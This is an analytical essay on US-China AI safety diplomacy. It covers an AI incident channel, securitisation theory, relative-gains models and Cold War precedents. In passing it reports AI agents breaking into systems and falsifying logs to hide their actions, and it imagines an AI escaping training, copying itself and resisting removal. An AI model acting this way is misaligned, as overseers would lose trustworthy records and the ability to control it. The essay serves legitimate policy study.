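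Taken literally, the first version would prohibit a ship's defence system that shoots down an incoming missile faster than a sailor could approve the shot. The other two would allow that system and much else. Under the last one, a commander could approve an operation and leave AI to choose hundreds of targets hours later. Centrum.cz's *An algorithm must not decide on life and death* asks whether it would be enough for someone to approve the whole operation or whether a commander must confirm each strike.

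The Chinese account leaves out the military. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz noted that the Foreign Ministry's statement mentioned no particular limits on military systems. Xi's phrase is compatible with what Bessent described, and there are no reports that Beijing has denied Bessent's account, but the phrase is too general to show much about what Xi promised.

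The 2026 understanding is broader than the one in Lima but much weaker. Both governments published the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, but only the American side has publicly described the 2026 military commitment, mainly in a television interview. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the commitment would work or be monitored. Trump said that "we didn't get into definitions".

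It may also require nothing new of the American armed forces. A Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard that leaves wide discretion to those who apply it. On 30 September Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, as The Epoch Times (2026) reported. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgment in the use of military AI, but Congress has not passed them.

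Trump spoke more warmly about cooperation after Shenzhen than he had in September. He told reporters that he and Xi would put "joint guardrails" in place, and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He was treating safety rules as ordinary policy, to be weighed against their cost. He also told reporters to remember that "whoever wins SI wins".

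### What each side says the talks are for

In his CNBC interview, Bessent also told American viewers that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models, that these models were "dangerous", and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Ten days earlier, before the ambassador and an audience that favoured good relations, he had spoken of risks to both countries. This difference fits Balzacq's argument that speakers adapt security claims to their audience.

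The claim about attacks was also too sweeping, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian portal were OpenAI's. Criminals may well prefer downloadable Chinese models, but unprotected models from any country carry the same risk and would be a sensible subject for the dialogue.

Bessent kept the two messages apart, saying there was "nothing to do with competition" in agreeing that a human must be involved before a major military operation begins. His reasoning is sound up to a point, because a country can try to build better AI than its rival and still want neither side's systems to start a war. It is less convincing for military AI whose advantage is speed, since keeping a person involved may reduce that advantage.

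Some former American officials defend talking to China as good for national security. They argue that when Chinese experts explain how they test a model, or what went wrong with one, they also reveal something about how capable their systems are and how well their government controls them. Without the talks, Washington would have to rely on published papers and spies for this information. An official could use this argument to win over members of Congress who distrust any agreement with Beijing.

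Chinese negotiators can also hear the argument that talks would help the United States learn about Chinese AI, and it gives them a reason to say less. In Geneva, the head of the Chinese delegation was a diplomat responsible for relations with North America, from whom the Americans were unlikely to learn much about work inside Chinese laboratories. Information would also flow both ways, and the country with the more advanced models would risk revealing more.

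Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, makes a more modest case in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and serve as a confidence-building measure. He also thinks the limited results of September may be close to the most the two governments can achieve, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. His case requires less from China, since governments can discuss the risks they fear without revealing what they have built.

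Chinese officials mostly justify the talks by appealing to the interests of humanity and object when Americans describe China as the danger, as Guo Jiakun did in September when he complained of "fear-mongering". On 13 November the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for more cooperation on AI and opposed excessive securitisation and politicisation, according to VOV's *China again urges the US to increase AI cooperation* (2026). When his ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, was asked three days later about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, she called AI the common wealth of all humanity and warned against "closed and exclusive" circles (Zeng, *Foreign Ministry: the two sides remain in contact about the leaders' meeting*, 2026, translated).

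Wang used the scholars' term as an accusation. Chinese diplomats regularly complain that Washington stretches the idea of security to cover ordinary trade. China would gain a great deal if the United States stopped treating chips as a security matter, but the complaint is partly fair. Beijing does discuss AI as a danger, and Xi himself spoke of "security risks" in Shenzhen, but it rejects accounts in which China is the source of that danger.

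### Whether the talks were securitised

The table sets out each step. Officials seldom said outright whom they wanted to protect or persuade, so those two columns are largely inference.

| Step | Who led | Danger named | To be protected | Main audience | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Chhabra and Center; Yang Tao | Misuse of AI, including by China; American restrictions | Each nation | Critics at home | None |
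| Lima, November 2024 | Biden; Xi | Machines deciding to use nuclear weapons | Humanity | Other governments; both militaries | Published statement |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump; Xi | None reported for AI | None reported for AI | Voters and business | None reported on AI |
| Trade talks, 20 September 2026 | Bessent; He Lifeng | AI incidents affecting national security | The nation, in Bessent's account | Reporters; trade officials | Channel proposed |
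| Washington, 25 September 2026 | Trump; Xi | AI incidents, undefined | "Americans", in the White House heading | The public in each country | Dialogue and channel agreed |
| New York speech, 10 November 2026 | Bessent | Risks of advanced AI; misunderstanding | Both countries | Business leaders and China specialists | None |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump; Xi | AI acting alone in war | Unstated | American viewers; the Chinese public | Unwritten understanding |

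The talks were not securitised by the Copenhagen School's standard. Nobody is on record as saying that a nation or humanity might not survive without them, and no audience had to accept an extraordinary measure. The two militaries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, so a channel for AI incidents is a normal arrangement between the two governments. When officials named a danger they wanted to address together, they described it mainly as a risk.

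The Treasury's lead is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it first appears. The department also enforces American sanctions and chairs the committee that reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. Bessent was already in charge of the trade talks with China, so Trump may have given him the AI dialogue for convenience. The lack of binding terms is also ambiguous, because rivals often prefer promises they can drop when they regard a subject as vital to their survival.

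The link to trade is better evidence. He Lifeng and Bessent discussed AI in the same round of talks as tariffs. A government that thought its survival depended on the outcome would probably have negotiated over AI separately.

American officials made securitising moves around the talks that presented China as a threat. Trump said that the winner of the AI race wins everything, and Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and urged American laboratories to stay ahead. They addressed American voters, companies and legislators, and the measures that matched their claims were the restrictions on chips and rented computing power. The Biden administration had likewise excluded its technology controls from the Geneva talks. The public record of the talks contains no comparable Chinese claim about the United States, although Beijing has treated AI as a matter of national security at home since at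 least 2017.

Both American administrations therefore kept the issues they had securitised out of the negotiations and discussed the rest in ordinary terms. This arrangement has lasted through spying allegations and new chip rules. But the AI dialogue is not backed by a treaty, and it depends on trade talks that could fail. In September the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months.

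## What security framing does to the terms of an agreement

American and Chinese officials have kept chips out of their AI talks, but the fear of helping a rival still limits what they can agree to. When two governments treat an issue as ordinary policy, each mostly asks whether a deal would leave it better off. A government that thinks it may one day have to fight its partner also asks how much the partner would gain. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains.

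### Counting the partner's gains

The American political scientist Joseph Grieco put the idea into a formula in a 1988 article, "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation". The value of an agreement to a state is

$$U = V - k(W - V)$$

where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. Grieco thought *k* was always above zero, even between allies. He expected it to be higher when the partner is a long-standing adversary, when the subject is security, and when the partner can easily turn its gains into other kinds of power. If officials persuade their government that AI is a matter of national survival and China is the threat, they raise *k*.

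Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement to share safety methods would bring the United States 4 units of benefit and China 6, and let *k* be the weight the United States gives to the 2-unit gap. With *k* = 1, the agreement is worth 4 − 1 × 2 = 2 to the United States, which should sign. With *k* = 3, it is worth 4 − 3 × 2 = −2, and the United States should refuse, even though it would still gain 4. The agreement's value falls to zero at *k* = 2. The decision changes only because the American attitude to China does, since the text of the agreement is the same in both cases.

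Now suppose that the agreement would also prevent an AI accident in which each country would lose 5. The American gain rises to 9 and the Chinese gain to 11. At *k* = 3 the agreement is worth 9 − 3 × 2 = 3 to the United States, so it is worthwhile again. Avoiding a shared loss raises both gains by the same amount without changing the gap between them, so the tipping point rises to *k* = 4.5.

Grieco gave too little weight to such losses. Lieshout (1992) objected in *Neo-institutional realism* that Grieco did not compare an agreement with what would happen without it. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance than it will, yet still join because the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Conversely, a state that stands to gain more than its partner may refuse because it prefers things as they are.

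Lieshout also found the formula milder than Grieco's argument. Grieco had written that a state will stay out of an arrangement if it expects its partner to gain more, however large its own gain. But if a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and *k* is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state should accept.

The formula also implies that negotiators for suspicious governments should ask for terms under which each side gives and receives the same, such as a visit for a visit. If both states have the same *k*, whatever one loses through the gap the other gains, so their results always add up to *V* + *W*. In the first example, China could pass one unit to the United States, leaving each with 5, and *k* would no longer matter. Safety knowledge is difficult to divide equally, because the country with the better models usually has more to teach, and half a testing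 method may be no use to anyone.

Nobody can measure the model's *k* directly, and anyone who infers it from a government's decision cannot then use it to explain that decision. The model also treats a government as a single decision-maker, although a treasury and a defence ministry may weigh the same gain differently. Finally, it covers one agreement at one moment and assumes *V* and *W* are known in advance, but neither side knows what an exchange of AI methods will be worth in two years.

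Political scientist Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) argued that concern over relative gains, meaning which side gains more, obstructs cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more competitors. It also matters less if the situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by cheating whatever the other does. The first point gives little reason for optimism about AI, where two countries are well ahead of the rest. The second is more hopeful, at least for accident alerts. A government whose AI agent has strayed into a rival's power grid has a selfish reason to admit it, because silence could bring retaliation for an attack it never ordered.

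### Which safety research rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and their co-authors judge possible areas of cooperation by four risks: relative gains, general advances in AI capabilities, leaked secrets and sabotage. They do not use Grieco's formula for relative gains. Of the four areas of technical AI safety they assess, they judge verification and shared protocols to be less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise rivals to avoid the harder two.

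Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it can confirm or refute an existing claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model, without uncovering anything new. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other, limited the sensors to certified types with an agreed resolution, so the observed country knew in advance how much its rival would see. AI verification still carries some danger. Inspectors who enter a data centre to count chips may also notice how its owners guard it, and a partner who helped design the checking method could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in public and paying outsiders to find the flaws.

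Protocols are written procedures, such as the steps a developer should follow before releasing a model. They mostly record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems to draft them. But governments and companies use international standards to favour themselves. At the International Telecommunication Union, Chinese actors have promoted standards that suited them and that China could then apply to foreign companies, although the paper treats such misuse as an exception.

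Shared infrastructure is riskier than software for running tests because people can use it for almost anything. A computing cluster built for safety research could also train a dangerous model, and either partner could tamper with it.

Evaluations, which measure what a model can do, pose a less obvious problem because they can also help improve it. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance to find out how dangerous it is, and developers can adopt the same techniques. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A numerical test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for. Rivals could avoid much of these problems by starting with tests for false or biased answers.

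By this ranking, the two governments have chosen one easy subject and one that could become hard. Bessent's promised exchange of testing methods would be an exchange of protocols if each side only described who tests a model, when, and what result would stop its release. If they also showed each other how to get the most dangerous answers out of a model, it would become an evaluation project and carry the same risks. A government that sees the other as the threat will probably keep to exchanging protocols, which is safer, though it would learn less.

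The ranking rests on its authors' judgement and leaves out the benefits of each area, which they say others should study. The omission matters particularly for verification, which is most useful for checking binding limits. Neither government has proposed such limits, so the safest research to share may serve agreements that don't yet exist.

Protocols require some common ground. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for it in 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies, collected in April 2024 and read in the original languages. The study found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on the need to tell users how a system works. Much of the American material came from Biden's order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. Similar words also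 do not prove similar aims, as the different uses of *anquan* show. Still, two governments that both worry about unreliable systems could at least compare how they define a failure.

### The incident channel as a design problem

Published statements about the channel leave nearly all of its design unspecified. Bessent added a little detail on 10 November when he spoke of prompt warnings about serious incidents, Sputnik reported. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

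Three analysts who spoke to VOA had different ideas of what counts as an AI incident. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, was thinking of unauthorised entry by an AI agent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson included accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI.

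The Hugging Face break-in would clearly meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold could produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them. If the threshold is high, the channel might go unused for years, and its staff would first use it in the middle of a crisis. No government will announce its own deliberate attacks, though it could use the channel to warn about criminals or to deny involvement.

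One recent episode does not fit these descriptions well. In the spring of 2026, while American forces were fighting Iran, Washington and Beijing came close to war over an intelligence report that an AI system had written and that was false, according to War on the Rocks (2026). Such an incident can happen without an agent breaking into anything. A duty to report it would require a government to admit to its rival that its intelligence had failed, and this is among the terms a security agency would be least likely to accept.

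Bucknall and colleagues recommend agreeing on a common definition of an AI incident, which types and sizes of event must be reported, and what information each recipient should get. Existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss what companies don't disclose. An official who distrusts the other side would presumably want a narrow definition for their own country and a broad one for the partner. Since both countries must sign the same text, they are more likely to agree on the narrow one.

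Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. A channel between governments would not have shortened OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about its agent's breach.

Both countries have some of the necessary reporting rules, though these were written for other purposes. Since November 2025, China's cybersecurity rules have given operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident. A California law in effect since January 2026 generally gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Under these rules alone, the Chinese government could learn of an accident within an hour, while the US federal government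 could still be waiting for California to tell it about one.

Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Sisson thinks news of an incident in nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. So far, the only office that either government has publicly connected with the follow-up is China's Commerce Ministry, which said in September that it would keep in close contact with the American side under the trade consultations, Global Times reported. Trade officials can arrange a meeting, but few have the technical skill to read an AI agent's activity log.

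Two states can run a communication channel through different kinds of agency. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the American one went into the State Department and the Soviet one into the defence ministry. A Chinese security ministry could likewise talk to an American standards agency. But each government would take the other's choice of agency as a sign of what it thought the channel was for, and the American agency might hesitate to send technical details to an intelligence service.

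An alert reveals that the sender's systems can fail, and probably something about how. If an AI agent escaped by a new method, a full explanation would give the rival that method. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, but that its durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

The sender may also be wrong. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. An honest official who relied on such logs would send a false account, and a suspicious recipient who later found the error would conclude the official had lied. A short first message would avoid some of these problems. It could say that an agent is loose, that nobody ordered an attack and that engineers are trying to stop the agent. The explanation could wait until somebody has checked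 the records. No government has published a format for such a message.

### Why analysts do not call it arms control

Arms control agreements limit what states may build or use, and most of the important ones include some way of checking compliance. The AI dialogue and the channel belong with confidence-building measures instead. War on the Rocks points out that they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between the two, and that they have no means of verification or enforcement.

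The same article explains why the two governments would probably not go further now. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and the great powers show little interest in replacing it. AI is also harder to limit than missiles, because cheating is difficult to detect and nobody is sure how much military advantage a government would give up. In Grieco's terms, governments can hardly estimate *W* for a limit on AI. But the gap between the two governments' gains from an alert line is small under almost any estimate, so even a government with a high *k* can sign.

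Such measures have been useful between enemies. The United States used its hotline to Moscow during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 2013 the two countries extended the work of the risk reduction centres to computer security incidents. Barack Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, which shows that a line meant for preventing accidents can also be used to make accusations.

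A government can ignore a voluntary measure when relations are worst. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart, although a line between the two ministries had existed for 15 years. War on the Rocks reasonably replies that a departure from expected behaviour can serve as an early warning. If China had answered test calls on an AI line every month and then stopped, Washington would learn that something had changed, but it would still have to work out how to respond.

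### Safety help between nuclear enemies

Governments have shared weapons safety technology with their enemies, as well as telephone lines. In a 2024 article, "Keep your enemies safer", Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asked when nuclear states help rivals make their weapons safer. In one of his cases, the United States shared permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear warheads. This worked because both sides wanted fewer accidents and the early locks were easy to explain safely.

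Ding argues that such help becomes harder to give as safety technology grows more complex. Political will is then not enough, because engineers have to pass on practical know-how in person, and they can do so without revealing secrets only if they have learned to trust each other.

Ding's argument suggests that governments should start with the AI equivalent of a simple warhead lock. A list of tests a model must pass before release might qualify. A technique for training a model to refuse dangerous requests probably would not, because researchers may need to see the model and its training data to copy the technique. This comparison is an inference, and it is limited because safety and capability overlap in AI in a way they do not in warhead locks.

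The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is an example of the harder kind of cooperation. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they could not agree on how to measure an explosion, and the treaty remained unratified. Weapons scientists joined the diplomats in Geneva in 1987 to work on the problem. The two sides then decided to explode one device in each country and let both sides measure each explosion, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

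The Americans wanted to use a method called CORRTEX. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described it in an interview for the Nuclear Museum. Technicians ran a cable down the hole beside the device, and the explosion crushed it from the bottom up. The faster the cable shortened, the bigger the explosion. The method meant letting a rival put equipment next to a nuclear device, which Hecker called "semi-intrusive". The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, that September. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

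Neither side stopped treating the other as a security problem. In the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), an American official who had worked on the negotiations recalled that both delegations included intelligence agents and that the presence of Soviet scientists caused tension among the test site's workers. The White House statement announcing the Nevada test (Reagan Library, 1988) also insisted that the United States had to keep testing nuclear weapons. The experiment suited that policy because it measured the size of tests without preventing them.

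Participants on the Soviet side valued the personal contact most. Viktor Mikhailov, who led their technical delegation in Nevada, thought talking to American nuclear physicists mattered more than the measuring procedures. This supports Ding's point about trust between engineers, though the participants may have spoken well of the project partly because they enjoyed it.

The sharing of warhead locks is stronger evidence about enemies than the experiment, because it took place in the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis, while the experiment came during the thaw under Mikhail Gorbachev. The two cases suggest that governments can share simple safety knowledge at the height of hostility, but that joint technical work has to wait until relations improve.

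### When security framing closes cooperation

The United States once helped lay the foundations of nuclear safety in China, and Chinese weapons scientists welcomed Americans to their most sensitive sites, according to *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, published by AFSA, the American diplomats' association. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid allegations that China had stolen American warhead designs. The governments nevertheless opened a centre for nuclear security training outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement there, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts from both countries met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

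Congress ended space cooperation with China in April 2011 by adding a clause to a spending bill. Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, had urged the move, citing Chinese espionage, the military's role in China's space programme and human rights. The clause barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China". Congress has kept renewing it, but later versions allow exceptions if NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that an activity would not transfer technology important to security or the economy.

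The clause looks extraordinary beside the same government's nuclear work with China. NASA could not hold an ordinary bilateral meeting with its Chinese counterpart, while American nuclear officials were helping to build the centre outside Beijing, which dealt with a subject at least as sensitive. Officials who expect punishment for helping an enemy will also often forbid more than the law does. In 2013, for example, NASA staff turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference on planets outside the solar system. Wolf himself objected that the law covered only bilateral activities, and NASA reversed the decision after other scientists threatened a boycott.

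Safety contacts survived in a narrow form. In 2021 NASA and the Chinese space agency exchanged data on the orbits of their spacecraft around Mars to avoid a collision. In October 2025 a NASA official said that the Chinese agency had warned NASA of a possible satellite collision for the first time and had offered to move its own satellite. An AI incident channel would serve a similar purpose. The warning came more than 14 years after the ban, but one case is not enough to show that the ban caused the delay.

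Restrictions on AI research have so far been less complete. In December 2024 the Biden administration renewed its 1979 general science and technology agreement with China for five years. The new version covers only basic research and leaves out critical and emerging technologies, including AI. The agreement survived because negotiators removed the subjects that Washington had securitised, much as they kept chips out of the Geneva talks.

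Some members of Congress wanted to go much further. In January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to prohibit Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese organisations. It did not distinguish safety research from any other kind. The bill went to a committee and had not come to a vote by the end of the year. In September 2025 the House of Representatives attached a broader measure, the SAFE Research Act, to its annual defence bill. It would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had worked with certain Chinese institutions in the previous five years. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped it from the final bill that December.

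The five-year rule would have punished people for collaborations that were permitted at the time, so an American AI safety researcher who expects Congress to try again has a reason to turn down a Chinese co-author now. Yet if the two governments wanted people on the incident line who already knew and trusted their counterparts, they would have to recruit from the researchers who have such co-authors.

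## Whether and how to return AI safety cooperation to ordinary policy

Frank Wolf left Congress in 2015, but his clause against space cooperation with China is still in force. Security restrictions often remain after their sponsors leave office. Before governments treat AI safety as a security matter too, they need a good reason and some idea of how they would stop.

### The case for security framing

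Leaders who would never read a draft technical standard will listen to a claim that the nation is in danger. Such a claim can also make companies act quickly. When the Commerce Department invoked national security in June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer in the world, and it is hard to think of an ordinary rule that would have done the same. Invoking national security makes even talks with Beijing easier to defend, as the former officials in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) argue.

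Security claims also bring in money, though it may go to the AI race instead of to safety. In 2024, for example, a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project so that the United States would build powerful AI first.

A more ambitious argument is that national self-interest, properly understood, favours restraint. Gideon Futerman, who had criticised *Situational Awareness* for putting the nation before humanity, made this case five months later in *The Manhattan Trap*, written with Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). They accept for the sake of argument two assumptions that advocates of a race make. One is that artificial superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, the system would have to improve too suddenly for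 rivals to catch up, and it would have to defeat their nuclear deterrents. The other is that governments are well informed, behave rationally and put their own survival first.

On these assumptions, the danger begins before anyone has built the system. As Futerman had already argued, a rival that expects its nuclear deterrent to fail has a motive to attack first, perhaps by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against the data centres. The rival might not attack if it failed to understand the technology, but then there would be no race. The racing state could try to keep its project secret, but the project would need enormous data centres, and even the Manhattan Project leaked. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spare time for safety.

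A state that finishes the system may lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman give no probability for this, but a system able to defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's, and a sudden jump in ability would leave little time to develop new methods of control. If the state keeps control, the few people in charge of the system will have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and voters, so an American victory could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

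Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. These are their illustrative payoffs to one state. (Read in the usual order, the table in the paper swaps the 0 and the 2, so the values here follow its text.)

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

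If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still work. Satellites that can spot a huge data centre, together with whistleblowers and outside auditors, might be enough. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to be above one half.

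The result depends heavily on valuing winning alone at 2. A president who was confident of controlling the system and did not mind the concentration of power might value it at 12. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

Another of their examples shows how a government can knowingly risk everyone's survival. The government thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so if it cares only about the nation, it will build. An agreement that cut the Chinese chance to 5 per cent would reverse the decision without requiring anyone to put humanity first, which is an advantage over the approach Sears favoured. But the argument covers only a race to superintelligence, not the general technological lead over China that Katzke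 and Futerman say most of Washington wants.

### Four objections and their replies

According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Trump's June 2026 order on AI innovation and security set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before release. Because the process is secret, outsiders cannot check whether officials have picked the right models. Publishing a list of worrying abilities could tell attackers what to look for, which is a reason to hide test results but hardly justifies hiding how many models the government has chosen.

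Secrecy also makes a bad decision harder to reverse. Lene Hansen of the University of Copenhagen points out in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) that citizens cannot campaign against a measure that keeps the relevant facts from them. Supporters of emergency action reply that open debate is slow. The United Nations, for example, consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and some experts still found the discussion abstract. The slowness of debate is a good reason to act first in a real emergency, but it does not justify keeping the measure for years afterwards without a debate.

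Security agencies gain power as well. The June order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of early access, and gives NIST, the standards agency, only a consultative role. The first three have staff with clearances and long experience of break-ins, and companies can decline to take part, which makes the shift modest so far. But as Tanner and colleagues note, the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding whether a model belongs on the list. Without a further stated purpose, officials who have access to a model may well find other uses for it.

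The last objection is that security talk turns a rival into an enemy, and the evidence for it is stronger for experts than for governments. In September 2026, after an essay by Amodei called for a slowdown that would preserve the American lead, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the *Financial Times* that tying AI safety to national security made cooperation harder. Her colleague Sun Chenghao said much the same about the accusations of distillation. In Al Bayan's Arabic version of the article, participants in unofficial talks said that both sides feared losing control of very powerful systems, so security talk put experts off even though they agreed about the danger. But the two governments set up their AI dialogue within two weeks of Amodei's essay, and Beijing would object to chip controls even if Washington justified them on purely commercial grounds.

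AI safety cooperation also faces obstacles as ordinary policy. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. If two American companies find this kind of cooperation difficult, no longer treating it as a security matter will not make it easy between the US and China.

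### Testing an emergency halt against Floyd's criteria

Most securitisation scholars distrust emergency measures without saying when one would be right. The security scholar Rita Floyd tried to do so in her 2019 book, *The Morality of Security*, by adapting just war theory, which covers when a war may begin, how armies may fight it and what they owe afterwards. Floyd lists five criteria for starting a securitisation, three for carrying it out and three for ending it in *Symposium introduction*.

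Imagine that an AI system escapes from a company during training, copies itself to computers in several countries and resists attempts to remove it. The American and Chinese governments agree to a 90-day halt on all training runs above a certain amount of computing power. They enforce the halt by emergency order, without waiting for legislation. The table applies Floyd's criteria to this case.

| Stage | Floyd's criterion | What the halt would need |
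|---|---|---|
| Starting | A real threat to existence, with a high enough probability | Evidence that such systems could kill on a large scale |
| Starting | Something that deserves protection | People everywhere, and not either country's lead in AI |
| Starting | Sincere intention | Both governments stop their own military training runs too |
| Starting | More expected good than harm | Safety gains that outweigh delayed research, lost income and added surveillance |
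| Starting | Better prospects than milder options | Reason to think that stopping one company would not be enough |
| Conduct | Measures that address only the threat | Small medical and weather models carry on |
| Conduct | Effective means that do the least harm | Inspectors count chips without copying models |
| Conduct | Respect for certain human rights | No detention of researchers without charge |
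| Ending | A prompt end once the threat has gone | Written conditions for restarting |
| Ending | A public end to the language and the measures | A joint announcement, after which the emergency powers lapse |
| Ending | Steps to prevent a relapse | Permanent rules that pass through normal legislation |

Floyd counts only the good that the measure is meant to achieve, so an American official could not defend the halt by saying it would also slow China down, and a Chinese official could not defend it by citing the chance to catch up.

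The requirement of a real threat is the hardest to meet. Floyd gives no number for "sufficiently high probability". Rataj, in a thesis on the theory, objects that judgments of capabilities and intentions are very uncertain, particularly between states that already fear each other. An AI system's intentions are no easier to judge than a government's. If an AI system escaped, officials would have logs and damaged computers to examine. A halt based only on a forecast would be much harder to justify, even if the forecast proved right.

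Even if Floyd's theory permits a halt, governments may not be obliged to order one. In a later book chapter, *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd argues that the duty arises only after milder measures have been tried at least once and have failed, because trying them is usually the best way to learn whether they work. Governments can skip this step when the evidence is already clear. For example, a government under attack from ballistic missiles does not have to try diplomacy before shooting them down. People who think the first serious loss of control over AI could leave no chance to recover will say that AI is a similar exception. Others will ask what evidence they have, which reopens the disagreement about probability.

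Ian Loader, a criminologist who replied to Floyd in the same symposium, objects that weighing the likely results of inaction, ordinary policy and emergency action takes time, and people who claim an emergency insist there is no time. For an AI halt, the two governments could do much of this weighing in advance by agreeing on what evidence would start a halt and what would end it. Loader would also rather strengthen ordinary politics so that it can handle danger without emergency measures, which suggests putting as much of the plan as possible into law. If both legislatures had approved the halt beforehand, it might no longer be an extraordinary measure.

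Floyd's theory is least helpful on who may decide. It does not require legitimate authority, because Floyd wants it to cover groups other than states. Two governments imposing a halt could use their control of chips and cloud services to stop a training run in Singapore or France, and Floyd's criteria would not entitle those countries to a vote.

### Détente and other ways out

Scholars call the return of an issue to ordinary policy desecuritisation. A government cannot achieve this just by declaring that something is no longer a threat, because such a declaration keeps people thinking in terms of threats, as Hansen observes. But Floyd wants a public declaration if possible. The two positions are compatible if officials announce that particular powers have ended and then treat the subject like any other.

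Hansen distinguishes four forms of desecuritisation. The oldest, change through stabilisation, comes from détente, the easing of tension between the Cold War blocs. The larger conflict remains, but the two sides stop treating every contact as a matter of survival. Wæver, whose theory grew out of détente, thought that if the West reassured Eastern European rulers that it accepted their position, they would have a weaker excuse for treating demands for change as a Western attack.

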